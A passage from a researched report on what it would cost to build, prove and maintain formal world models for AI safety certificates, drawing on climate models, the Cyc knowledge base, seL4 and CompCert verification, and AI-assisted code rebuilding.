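Missing code would be a more serious problem for a formal world model, because an auditor rechecking an old safety certificate would need the exact version of the model behind it, along with its data and settings. Keeping these costs little compared with building the model, but the record of climate modeling suggests that they won't be kept unless someone requires it and pays for it.

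### When the institution is at risk

Upkeep also depends on an institution continuing to employ the people who understand the model. NCAR has developed climate and weather models since the 1960s. *UW scientists decry plans to dismantle national climate center* (Pailthorp, 2026) reports that about 800 people work at NCAR's main site in Boulder, Colorado. On December 16, 2025, the Trump administration announced plans to dismantle NCAR, according to Live Science's *Forced closure of premier US weather-modeling institute could endanger millions of Americans*.

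The following month, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which sponsors NCAR, asked for ideas on how to divide the center's work among other institutions (CPR News, *As the Trump administration targets NCAR, scientists rally to defend the ‘mothership’*, 2026). In February, the NSF said it would hand NCAR's supercomputing center to another operator. About 1,500 researchers from more than 500 universities use the center's computers (Freedman, *Trump admin is pulling supercomputers out of key weather and climate research*, 2026).

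UCAR, the university consortium that runs NCAR, sued four federal agencies in March. On June 1, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the transfer of the supercomputing center, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The American Institute of Physics' news service reports that the judge found the transfer would cause irreparable harm, including the loss of employees.

Some of the damage had begun before the order. Waldman's *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center* (2026) reported that week that staff were leaving, equipment had been offered for sale and several critical projects had paused. In August an environmental group filed a second federal lawsuit to stop the closure, according to Heltzell's *Environmental group sues over plan to shutter NCAR* (2026).

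If NCAR closed, CESM's code would survive, since García-Rodríguez and colleagues were able to download it without restrictions. Another institution could take over the model, but it would have to hire some of the same people or spend years relearning what they knew. The closure would also affect Norway's climate model, which includes substantial parts of CESM.

A world model with a permanent staff of 100 would face the same risk. Its funders would need to secure several years of salaries in advance, or arrange for a second institution to learn the model while the first was still working on it. The second option would raise the labor cost because two teams would have to understand the same code.

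### Revising a model that a proof depends on

Climate modelers can release an improved model without showing that every earlier conclusion still holds. But a safety proof covers only one version of a world model, so its builders have to check after each revision whether the proof still applies.

A safety proof carries over to a revised model if the revision allows no behavior that the old model ruled out. Suppose a team has proved that an AI system is safe under every behavior in a set M, and the revised model allows the set M′. If M′ lies entirely within M, the proof already covers the revised model. Otherwise, the team has to extend the proof or find a new one.

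In the braking example, the model allowed stopping distances from 30 to 60 meters. The proof would still hold with new brakes that stop the car in 35 to 42 meters. If the car needed 65 meters on a patch of ice, the proof would no longer apply to that road.

In 2013, the IPCC lowered the minimum of its 2007 range for climate sensitivity. A proof that treated the 2007 range as a strict limit would no longer have held, unless it used only the upper end. Builders would therefore need to record which assumptions each proof uses, so that they could tell which proofs a revision affects.

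The team could also divide the model into components and set limits on what each component passes to the others. If a new cloud component stayed within its limits, the team would have to recheck that component but not the ocean component. This would work less well for a model whose components depend on each other as much as those of today's climate models do.

Repairing a proof takes time as well as labor. Until the team finishes, the operators have to stop the AI system, restrict it to actions that another proof covers, or run it without a valid certificate. If two revisions a year void the proof and each repair takes two months, the operators have no valid certificate for four months of the year.

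Wider limits would cause fewer of these interruptions, but less would be proved. Some other upkeep would become cheaper, because a proof about equations does not depend on which computer runs the simulation. Moving the simulation to a new computer would require a new proof only if the safety claim also covered the program's code or its rounding errors.

In some domains, builders could leave the model unrevised for years, as US reactor regulators did with their pessimistic assumptions between 1974 and 1988. The regulators could do this partly because steam and water behave the same way from one decade to the next. An unrevised model of an economy would go out of date much sooner, and the AI system's own decisions could speed this up by changing how people behave.

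## Large hand-built knowledge bases

A knowledge base stores facts and rules as statements in formal logic, which a program combines to draw conclusions. In form, it is closer to a formal world model than a climate model is, because every statement has an exact meaning that people can read and dispute. The best-known attempt to write one by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas and moved to his own company, Cycorp, about ten years later. He wanted it to contain common sense, by which he meant the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume every reader already has.

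### Writing an assertion

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, work through an example of only eight words: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader understands at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death, although neither sentence states it. Before a program can reach the same conclusions, someone has to supply the rules. In simplified notation, two of them are:

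reactsTo(x, e, t) → consciousOf(x, e, t)

consciousOf(x, e, t) → alive(x, t) and (witnessed(x, e) or heardOf(x, e))

According to the first rule, a person who reacts to an event is conscious of it at the time of the reaction. According to the second, the person must then be alive and must have witnessed the event or heard of it. Wellington's sadness was a reaction to Napoleon's death, so he must have outlived Napoleon. If another entry places Wellington somewhere else that day, the rule that nobody can be in two places at once implies that he did not witness the death and must have heard of it.

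These rules show that Wellington heard the news, but they give no reason to expect it. Lenat and colleagues added that what famous people do is widely publicized, especially to their rivals. Then they asked why anyone would pass the news along, and ended up entering a tree of human goals that included curiosity and self-importance.

Deciding what a sentence means can take as much thought as finding the rules behind it. One article described grebes, a family of water birds, as having small wings, and the team found six possible meanings. The wings could be short compared with a meter stick, or short compared with the bird's other parts. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of other water birds. The team defined a separate relation for each meaning.

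Most assertions in Cyc are true only by default. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the example that people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, which is false during heart surgery. Cyc's staff therefore assign every assertion to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light to see by. At first they also gave each assertion a numerical certainty, but they stopped because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The program now collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

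*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes how people also have to check each entry by hand before it goes in, to confirm that it is correct by default, general enough, and in the right context.

### Forecasts and totals for Cyc

The 1985 plan was to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. Lenat and colleagues assumed that a lightly trained worker could enter one paragraph a day, which comes to 150 person-years at 200 working days a year. They hoped to finish in about a decade. The estimate left out the first 1% of the articles and the first half of the common-sense knowledge, which the researchers were entering themselves at a much slower rate. In a 1986 book on artificial intelligence, Time-Life Books credited Lenat with a higher estimate of 350 person-years and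 250,000 rules.

The team also predicted that the work would get easier. In the fall of 1985, an average article required dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that after a few thousand articles, they would need only about one new entry for every ten articles. Otherwise, they would need new tools and perhaps a new way of organizing the knowledge to stop it from "continuing to explode in size".

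Ten years later, Lenat reported that the project had used a "person-century" of effort. The staff had written about a million axioms by hand, using some 100,000 concepts. He had chosen a million as the critical mass that would allow Cyc to acquire further knowledge by reading and machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s.

Cyc therefore reached a million axioms with less labor than forecast in 1985. The comparison is loose, because the team had switched from encoding the encyclopedia's text to encoding the unstated knowledge behind it. The forecast was more seriously wrong about what a million axioms would make possible, since Cycorp's staff were still checking entries by hand almost thirty years later.

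Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, estimates that 40 years of work produced 30 million rules, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years. Cycorp published few figures, so Liu collected them from Lenat's papers, talks and interviews. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) claims tens of millions of rules after 35 years of work, which is consistent with Liu's rule count.

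Dividing these totals gives 15,000 assertions per person-year, at about $7 each. The rate was about 10,000 per person-year up to 1995, so it rose by only about half in the following decades, if the staff counted assertions the same way throughout.

### Why the average misleads

A person working COCOMO II's 152 hours a month would have to write an assertion about every seven minutes to reach 15,000 a year. That is too fast for rules like the ones about Wellington. Liu cites Lenat's estimate of about 80 minutes per rule, including the time to interview experts and test the result. At that pace, a person could write nearly 1,400 rules a year at about $73 each, and 30 million would take almost 22,000 person-years. Most of Cyc's entries must have been much simpler, or programs must have helped produce them.

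The order of the work also affects the cost. When the team first described irrigation at length, they noticed that nearly all of the description applied to transporting anything, so they moved those parts to the general concept of transporting. They could then quickly add evaporation, clouds and rain as further cases of transporting. A team that stopped after writing the general concepts would report a higher cost per assertion than one that inherited them.

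Lenat called the precise number of assertions a "red herring". Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations, which recorded facts such as that surgeons are doctors. It also had one rule that two occupations are likely to be independent unless one is a kind of the other. Instead of writing the rule, its staff could have entered another million statements, such as that surgeons are rarely masons. If a program had generated those statements from the rule, the number of assertions about occupations would have risen a thousandfold without any new knowledge, and their average cost would have dropped from $7 each to less than a cent.

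A column in Cognitive World applies the same reasoning to Google, whose search engine could draw on 70 billion items when Cyc had 15 million, most of which were general rules.

Liu also finds the cost fell over time, from about $5 per assertion between 1990 and 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. He suggests the later entries may have been easier because many were business rules that a customer had already written down. The size of the fall is uncertain because both figures are below the overall average of about $7, which is possible only if the years they leave out were far more expensive.

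### Other knowledge bases

Heiko Paulheim, in *How Much Is a Triple?* (2018), estimated the cost per statement of five knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts that link one thing to another. For Cyc, he used earlier totals than Liu's. Volunteers edited Freebase, a public database, so he had to put a price on their time. Programs built the other three by extracting facts from existing text.

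| Knowledge base | How it grew | Cost per statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Specialists wrote rules and facts | About $7 | Calculated from Liu |
| Cyc | The same, with earlier totals | $5.71 | Paulheim |
| Freebase | Volunteers entered facts | $2.25 | Paulheim |
| NELL | A program read web pages | 14.25 cents | Paulheim |
| DBpedia | Programs extracted facts from Wikipedia | 1.85 cents | Paulheim |
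| YAGO | Programs extracted facts from Wikipedia and a dictionary | 0.83 cents | Paulheim |

Automatic extraction appears up to several hundred times cheaper than writing by hand, but the estimates for DBpedia and YAGO leave out the labor of the volunteers who wrote Wikipedia. Extraction also produces a different kind of knowledge. A typical DBpedia statement gives a city's population, and nobody can derive from it what happens when the city floods. Builders of a formal world model could fill in its data cheaply this way where good sources exist, but they would still need another source for the rules.

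Project Halo is a better guide to the cost of writing rules. Paul Allen's company Vulcan paid three teams, including one from Cycorp, to each encode the same 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus. Their programs had to answer new questions like those on an American college-placement exam and explain the answers. Noah Friedland and colleagues report in *Project Halo* (2004) that all three did about as well as the median student. The encoding cost about $10,000 a page.

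$10,000 pays for about five weeks of work at Cyc's average of $100,000 per person-year. A page of ten paragraphs would have taken two weeks at the pace Lenat and colleagues forecast in 1985. The extra labor is not surprising, since the Halo teams had to encode chemistry well enough to solve problems with it, and examiners tested the result.

SNOMED CT, a terminology that hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures, is a large knowledge base in daily use. It has more than 350,000 concepts, and an international body funded by its member countries updates it regularly. The cost of the labor behind it is hard to estimate. The US government agreed in 2003 to pay $32.4 million for a license, but we can't infer from that fee what the terminology cost to build.

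SNOMED CT's designers chose a much weaker logic than Lenat did. They can define bacterial pneumonia as pneumonia caused by bacteria, but they cannot write most of the rules in the Wellington example. Because the logic is so limited, a program can find every case where one concept falls under another, across the whole terminology, in less than a minute.

This speed helps people find mistakes. *Debugging SNOMED CT* (Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, 2008) discusses a version that implied that amputating a finger was a kind of hand amputation. A person still has to notice that such a conclusion is wrong, but the paper describes a method for then finding the few definitions responsible among hundreds of thousands.

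XCON shows how quickly hand-written rules can go out of date. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers in many combinations of parts. The program checked each order and worked out which cabinets, boards and cables the order needed. McDermott began in late 1978, and Digital was using the program by early 1980, little more than a year later.

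But Digital kept changing its products. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), by Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen, reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years, that about half of them changed every year, and that the system was becoming harder to change. Altering a rule may take less work than writing a new one, but changing half the rules every year still suggests much heavier upkeep than the 10% a year that seems plausible for a model of an active science.

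### Why Cyc fell short

Cyc never began to learn by reading without human help, and people who have studied the project disagree about why. It may have needed more labor. By Liu's account, Lenat expected Cyc to reach the break-even point at about 10 million facts in 1994 or 1995, and later hoped for 100 million by 2007. It has 30 million, still well short of the second target.

However, the target size kept changing. Lenat first set it at a million axioms, which the project reached. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he cited the "doneness" of Cyc as one reason for selling it, and most of what remained to add concerned particular fields such as finance or oncology. By Liu's figures, Cyc had only about 15 million assertions around that time. If Lenat was right that Cyc was largely complete, a lack of entries cannot explain why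 it did not start to learn. The 1985 forecast offered a better test, the number of new common-sense entries per article, but Lenat's 1995 paper does not report it.

Another explanation is that Cyc's scope had no limit. Lenat and colleagues considered restricting it to, for example, static physical objects, but found it hard to imagine any restriction that would not defeat its purpose. They expected much of its power to come from analogies between distant subjects, such as treating medicine as warfare, with infection as invasion and drugs as weapons.

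*Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper from the Cyc project, defends this breadth with the example of an expert system for skin diseases. The system's rules are useless for an object outside its domain, and it cannot detect when an object is outside. The argument is sound for a program that must handle any question a user might ask. It also explains why the work had no natural end, since any subject might be relevant to any other.

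Weak inference may have been just as damaging. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. A program with millions of statements can combine them in far more ways than it has time to try. Lenat gave up completeness, the guarantee that the program will eventually find every conclusion that follows, to get a language that could express beliefs, intentions and statements about other statements.

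Cyc's developers made up for this with labor. By Liu's account, when the program ran out of time on a problem, they asked an expert for shortcuts and added them to the program, sometimes as a new inference module. They eventually had more than 1,000 specialized modules. The most general module was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and they switched it off in 2010. The cost per assertion therefore includes years of work on the programs that use the assertions, and that work grew as Cyc took on new kinds of problems.

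The harshest diagnosis is that writing knowledge by hand was the wrong way to build general intelligence, as Sutton's argument about computation would suggest. Liu finds a tension in Lenat's position. Lenat had long maintained that a program could not understand language until someone had written down a large stock of common sense for it. Yet in their 2023 paper, he and Marcus hoped that neural networks, which had learned from text without one, would translate English into Cyc's formal language.

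Liu also concludes that Cyc shows no evidence of general intelligence, and says Cycorp's secrecy and insularity made matters worse. He thinks Cyc's known commercial uses look much like the expert systems and database tools that other companies sell. He may be right, but the same secrecy makes it difficult to explain Cyc's failures. Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it failed on a given problem because a fact was missing or because the program could not find the right chain of facts in time.

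Marcus defended Cyc in an essay after Lenat's death in 2023. He describes it as a pioneering experiment that "never fully gelled", neither a success nor a failure. He concedes that it was unwieldy and that its proprietary code was its biggest problem for academics. But he thinks that Lenat chose the right problem, and that machines still have to represent common sense and reason about it, though with a different approach. As evidence, he cites a mistake by Google's chatbot Bard, but a chatbot from 2023 is a poor guide to what current language models can do.

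Marcus also quotes Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University whose group used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus credits Cyc with the first demonstration that formal statements could capture significant portions of common sense, and thinks it is still the most expressive of the large knowledge bases. This defense matters more for formal world models than the question of general intelligence, because a world model has to describe its domain precisely but does not need to learn by reading.

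### A model of one domain

Unlimited scope is the easiest of these problems to avoid. XCON's builders knew what a correct answer looked like, and the Halo teams knew which 70 pages to encode. A world model for one kind of decision would have a similar boundary. At Halo's cost per page, encoding a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million, or about 100 person-years of work at Cyc's average cost per person-year. That is well within the range of cost and labor for simulation codes in engineering and physics, although a textbook leaves out much of what a safety claim would require.

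Cyc's commercial work gives reason to doubt that such a boundary can be firm. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies, based on questions that doctors typed in English. According to Liu, Lenat said that this took 120,000 new assertions, or about eight person-years at Cyc's average rate, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the questions were already in its knowledge base. If the new assertions made up the other 5%, the task drew on about 2.4 million assertions, or 160 person-years of work.

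Lenat had an interest in showing that customers needed the rest of Cyc, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figure. Some of the general knowledge may have been needed only to interpret the doctors' questions, which a world model would not have to do. Still, a medical model would need some facts from outside medicine, for instance that patients forget to take their pills. A sound over-approximation could cover this by allowing a patient to skip any dose.

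Inference would still be a problem in a single domain. SNOMED CT's designers avoided it by accepting a language that cannot describe how a disease develops from day to day. A world model usually has to describe change over time, often with equations, so its builders would need a more expressive language and would face something like Lenat's trade-off. If they gave up completeness, their program would miss some valid conclusions and might fail to certify a safe action, but this would not make its proofs wrong or lead it to certify a dangerous action.

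Default rules are a greater danger, because a program can draw a false conclusion from a rule that is only usually true. For a safety proof, the builders would have to state every exception to each rule or weaken the rule until it had none. The rule about noses, for example, would have to account for darkness, masks, blindness and people facing away. Cyc's staff could leave such cases to a context or a later correction, so the project's average of $7 per assertion probably understates the cost of one strong enough to support a proof, even if AI can now write much of the first draft.

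## What formal proof adds to the cost

The costs of the large simulation models don't include the labor of proving anything about them, because nobody wrote the models to support machine-checked proof. Cyc's staff did write in formal logic, but they accepted rules that are only usually true. The best guide to the labor of proof is formal software verification, in which people prove that a program meets an exact specification and a computer checks every step.

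### What a proof requires

A proof about a program needs exact semantics, a mathematical definition of what every statement in the program does. Ordinary programming languages don't fully supply one. The C standard, for instance, leaves the result of some operations undefined, so people who verify C programs usually restrict themselves to part of the language and define that part themselves. Verifying a climate model would require definitions of Fortran, of how each processor rounds numbers, and of how thousands of processors exchange data.

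A specification can easily require too little. Gernot Heiser's blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order and as long as the input, a program that ignores the numbers in the input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would meet it. Requiring every output number to occur in the input is still not enough, because a program could turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each addition makes the proof longer, even though the sorting program stays the same.

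People also have to state the proof's assumptions, for example that the processor works as its manual describes, and they have to repair the proof whenever the program changes.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel that Heiser helped to build. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when a team in Australia finished proving it correct in July 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C but not the assembly code or the code that starts the kernel.

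In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe writing an abstract specification of what each operation should do and a more detailed design of how to do it. They then proved that the design can do only what the abstract specification allows, and that the C code can do only what the design allows. In the vocabulary of world models, the abstract specification is a sound over-approximation of the code. Many safety properties that hold for the specification therefore also hold for the code, and the specification is much easier to reason about.

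| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving the design against the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proving the C code against the design | 3 |
| Later proofs about security, the compiled program, a faster message path and system setup | 8.5 |

The first correctness proof took 20.5 person-years, about nine times as much labor as the kernel itself. Most figures up to that point are rough, conservative estimates, while the team counted much of the later work week by week. Since other projects can reuse the tools, Klein and colleagues expected a team building a new kernel the same way to need about six person-years for the proof.

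Much of this labor went into finding mistakes. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team began proving it correct, and the proof revealed another 144. The proof of the design had already led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half to correct errors and the rest to simplify the proof. Klein and colleagues consider this freedom to rearrange the kernel essential to finishing in the time available. People trying to verify an existing climate model would have much less of this freedom.

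The theorem guarantees that the verified code always behaves as the abstract specification allows, so it never crashes or writes past the end of a memory buffer. The team later proved that programs cannot change or read data without permission, and that the compiled kernel matches the C code. They still assumed that the hardware, assembly code, startup code and cache management were correct. They also did not prove that a program cannot infer secrets from how long operations take. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an effort to close that gap, which relies entirely on a new agreement about what the hardware must guarantee.

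### CompCert and the extrapolation to a million lines

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine code, and its developers proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the original. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* reports that 24% of the text, about 10,000 lines, defines the compiler and its languages. The proof seems to have been worth the labor. Researchers quoted on seL4's website spent six years of processor time looking for cases where a development version of CompCert produced wrong code, and found none.

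The simplest way to estimate the labor needed for a larger proof is to scale these figures up by length. Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines is 2.3 person-years per thousand lines, so a million lines would take 2,300 person-years. That is more than twice what the modelers in Paris suggested for their whole climate model. But the estimate depends heavily on which labor it includes.

| Basis | Person-years | Per thousand lines | For a million lines |
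|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, whole proof project | 20 | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| seL4, without general tools | 11 | 1.3 | 1,300 |
| seL4, estimate for a repeat | 6 | 0.7 | 700 |
| CompCert | 3 | 0.3 | 300 |

Heiser complains that other researchers keep quoting the 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, when the work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years and 165,000 handwritten lines. He is right for estimating how much work a second project would take. But the first team to verify a physical model may have to build its own tools, and then the larger figure is a better guide. CompCert's rate is not strictly comparable, because its developers wrote it in a more compact language than C.

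Proof can also be cheaper than the conventional alternative. Klein and colleagues calculate that seL4 cost $362 a line, including the proof, while the industry rule of thumb was $1,000 a line for a level of security certification with weaker requirements than the proof meets.

### How effort grows with size

All four rows of the table assume that a program ten times as long takes ten times as much work to verify. The seL4 group tested this in three studies of its own records. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found that longer code tends to have longer specifications. Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) found that effort rises in proportion to proof length across nine related projects. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 proved statements and found that proof length grows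 with the square of the statement's size, measured by how many definitions the statement depends on.

In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) combine these results and infer that effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. A million lines is 115 times the length of seL4. If the specification grew in proportion, the proof would take about 264,000 person-years (115² × 20), compared with 2,300 if effort grew linearly.

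The square plausibly comes from checking every operation against every invariant, a condition that all operations must preserve. One invariant might be that no part of the kernel refers to an object after deleting it. Most of the work on seL4's design went into invariants, and a program with twice as many operations and twice as many invariants has four times as many combinations to check.

But the evidence is too weak to support a forecast of 264,000 person-years. The three studies measured different things. Matichuk and colleagues got a good fit only after leaving out definitions that turned out not to matter to the proof. When Blanchette and colleagues applied the method to a public archive of 215 proof projects, it fitted about 50 of them well, mainly those about software. Even among those, the multiplier on the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29.

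Comparisons of whole systems also give mixed results. By Heiser's figures, seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as that of SeKVM, a similar verified system. Its proof is 6.9 times as long, close to the 8.3 expected if proof length grew with the square of specification length. However, a third system, CertiKOS, has a shorter specification than SeKVM but a proof four times as long as SeKVM's. All three programs have fewer than 10,000 lines, so any estimate for a million lines goes far beyond the data. One group tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which had roughly 100,000 lines. According to Klein and colleagues, the group eventually gave up and demonstrated its techniques on a small, idealized version.

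If proof effort grows with the square of program size, splitting a program into k equal, independent parts divides the total effort by k. The 264,000 person-years would fall to 2,300 with 115 parts the size of seL4, and to 264 with 1,000 parts of 1,000 lines each. Heiser, who makes this argument, warns that it is greatly oversimplified. The parts' combined specifications would be longer than the original, and someone would have to prove that the parts work together.

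He also doubts that anyone could divide seL4 this way, because almost everything in it is connected to everything else. Climate models are hard to divide for the same reason. The cost of proof for a formal world model could therefore depend far more on the number of independent parts than on the number of lines of code.

### Keeping the proof up to date

The seL4 team's experience of changing a verified program shows the same dependence on connections. Klein and colleagues describe four kinds of change.

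| Change | Time to design and write | Labor to prove again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local speed improvement | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New operation that combines existing ones | 1 day | About a week or less |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | | About 1 person-year |

The third change altered 12% of the Haskell prototype and added another 37%. The team had derived the formal design from this prototype, and proving the kernel again took about 32% as much effort as they had already spent on verification. The reply permissions affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel had to create and delete these permissions in the middle of other operations, which broke several invariants that the rest of the proof relied on.

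A new cloud formula in a climate model could be just as disruptive to any proof that relied on limits on the energy balance, rainfall or winds. The 10% a year that seemed plausible for ordinary upkeep may therefore be too low for a model with proofs, unless its builders can confine most changes to one part. But the seL4 team no longer has to fix programming errors in the verified code, a frequent job in other software.

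The proof has also grown much faster than the kernel. By 2014 the team was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, up from the 200,000 usually quoted for the first proof. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the total had reached about a million. Much of the growth came from proving new properties and covering new types of processor.

Each type of processor needs its own funded proof work. In 2022 Proofcraft, a company that extends the seL4 proofs, had funding for only the first part of the correctness proof for 64-bit Arm processors. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the company has since finished that proof and the main security proofs. Later versions can cost much less. In *The next 700 verified seL4 platforms*, Klein (2025) says that the share of Arm platforms with a verified kernel rose from 13% to 90% in a year, after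 the company began to generalize and automate this work. One new platform needed no work from proof specialists.

### Why a physical domain is different

An operating system kernel's state is a finite set of bits, and its designers chose how each operation changes them. A climate simulation only approximates continuous quantities, such as temperature and pressure, at certain points and times. A proof about the climate would have to bound the errors from the grid, the time steps, the rounding and the model's physics.

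Such bounds can widen quickly. If small differences in the weather double every two days, the bounds on the simulated state become a billion times wider in 60 days. A useful proof about the climate would therefore have to rely on quantities that stay within limits however the weather changes, such as total energy, rather than follow the weather from day to day.

Uncertain measurements add to the work. People verifying a program can read its constants in the code, but scientists know many physical constants only within a range, and a strict proof has to hold for every combination of values within those ranges. Twenty uncertain constants have about a million combinations of highest and lowest values alone, and the worst case may lie between those extremes.

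The most basic difference is that the world has no source code. The seL4 team could prove that their specification covers everything the C code does because they had both in the same proof assistant. The atmosphere can't be put in a proof assistant, so the claim that a model covers everything the atmosphere does has to rest on physical law and validation. The seL4 team had a smaller version of this problem with the processor, and they simply assumed that it works correctly.

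ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding work on these problems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the agency's program, Ammann wants a common mathematical language for systems that are continuous or random, including those with uncertainties that nobody can assign a probability to. Ammann suggests that for scientific models, such as those of climate, verification may have to check for consistency rather than correctness. That would make the models easier to audit, but a consistent model can still leave out the process that causes a disaster.

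### Proofs about a small abstraction

Some safety proofs can avoid most of these difficulties by using a sound over-approximation. In the case of the braking car, let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the car's speed, and suppose that the brakes always slow the car at a rate of at least b. The distance left over after the longest possible stop is

h = d − v²/(2b)

If the car is braking at some rate a, which is at least b, then h changes at the rate

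dh/dt = −v + va/b = v(a/b − 1) ≥ 0

If h, which engineers call a barrier function, is above zero when the driver brakes, it stays above zero and the car never hits the obstacle. With a braking deceleration b of 5 meters per second squared, a car traveling at 25 meters per second stops within 62.5 meters. The proof takes a few lines and needs no model of tires, brake pads or asphalt.

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues did something similar for a real system in 2015. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Using simple equations of motion, the researchers proved which positions and speeds make each instruction safe. They then compared ACAS X's instructions with the theorem and found some that conflicted with it. Their paper has seven authors, so even a full year's work from each would total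 only seven person-years.

Boeing's autonomous helicopter is another example, and the labor behind it is better documented. It flew in HACMS, a program in which the US military research agency DARPA tested whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. Its mission computer ran on seL4, which separated critical functions from ordinary Linux software. According to Klein and colleagues, a team of hired attackers had broken into earlier versions of the program's vehicles. On the new system, the attackers received full control of the Linux software but could not break out of it or disrupt the rest.

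The protection depends largely on seL4's integrity property, that no program can change data without permission. The team proved this property for the abstract specification in 7.4 person-months, and estimates that proving it directly for the source code would have taken about ten times as long. But the shorter proof applies to the real kernel only because 20.5 person-years of earlier work connected the specification to the code. The proof shows that attackers cannot tamper with the flight software, but it contains no aerodynamics, so it does not show that the software flies safely.

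The proof about the braking car also depends on someone first measuring b on wet roads and with worn tires.

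## How far AI reduces the labor

People wrote most of the models described so far by hand. In 2026, AI systems rebuilt or translated entire programs in hours or days, and they have begun to write long machine-checked proofs. The labor savings are large where the result can be checked reliably, but much smaller across whole software projects, because people still have to review the code and decide what it should do.

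### Rebuilding a program from its behavior

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, requires an AI system to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The system can run the original, read its documentation and see some example tests, but it has no internet access. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that a system cannot pass by storing the expected answers in a table.

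One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost roughly $6,000 to $49,000 at the $150,000 a year that Easterbrook assumed for climate modelers. The best versions failed only one of 2,001 tests, which covered a rarely used command.

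Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that even the most successful model at rebuilding programs, Opus 4.7, had a success rate of only 56%. The original programs are open source, so the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that AI systems rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they seemed to remember. Memorization therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

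The June figure probably understates what AI can do now. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares several newer models and ranks Claude Fable 5.1 above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on software engineering.

Rebuilding gotree also takes much less work than creating it. COCOMO II predicts about five person-years for a new program of 16,000 lines, around 15 times Epoch AI's highest estimate for a person copying gotree. Much of the difference presumably comes from design decisions that anyone copying a program can learn from its behavior.

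### Translating half a million lines

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is a much larger example. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines excluding comments, and that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work in 11 days for about $165,000.

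Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has a stake in the result. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which supports Sumner's statement that the new version is in everyday use.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, and Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another corrected them.

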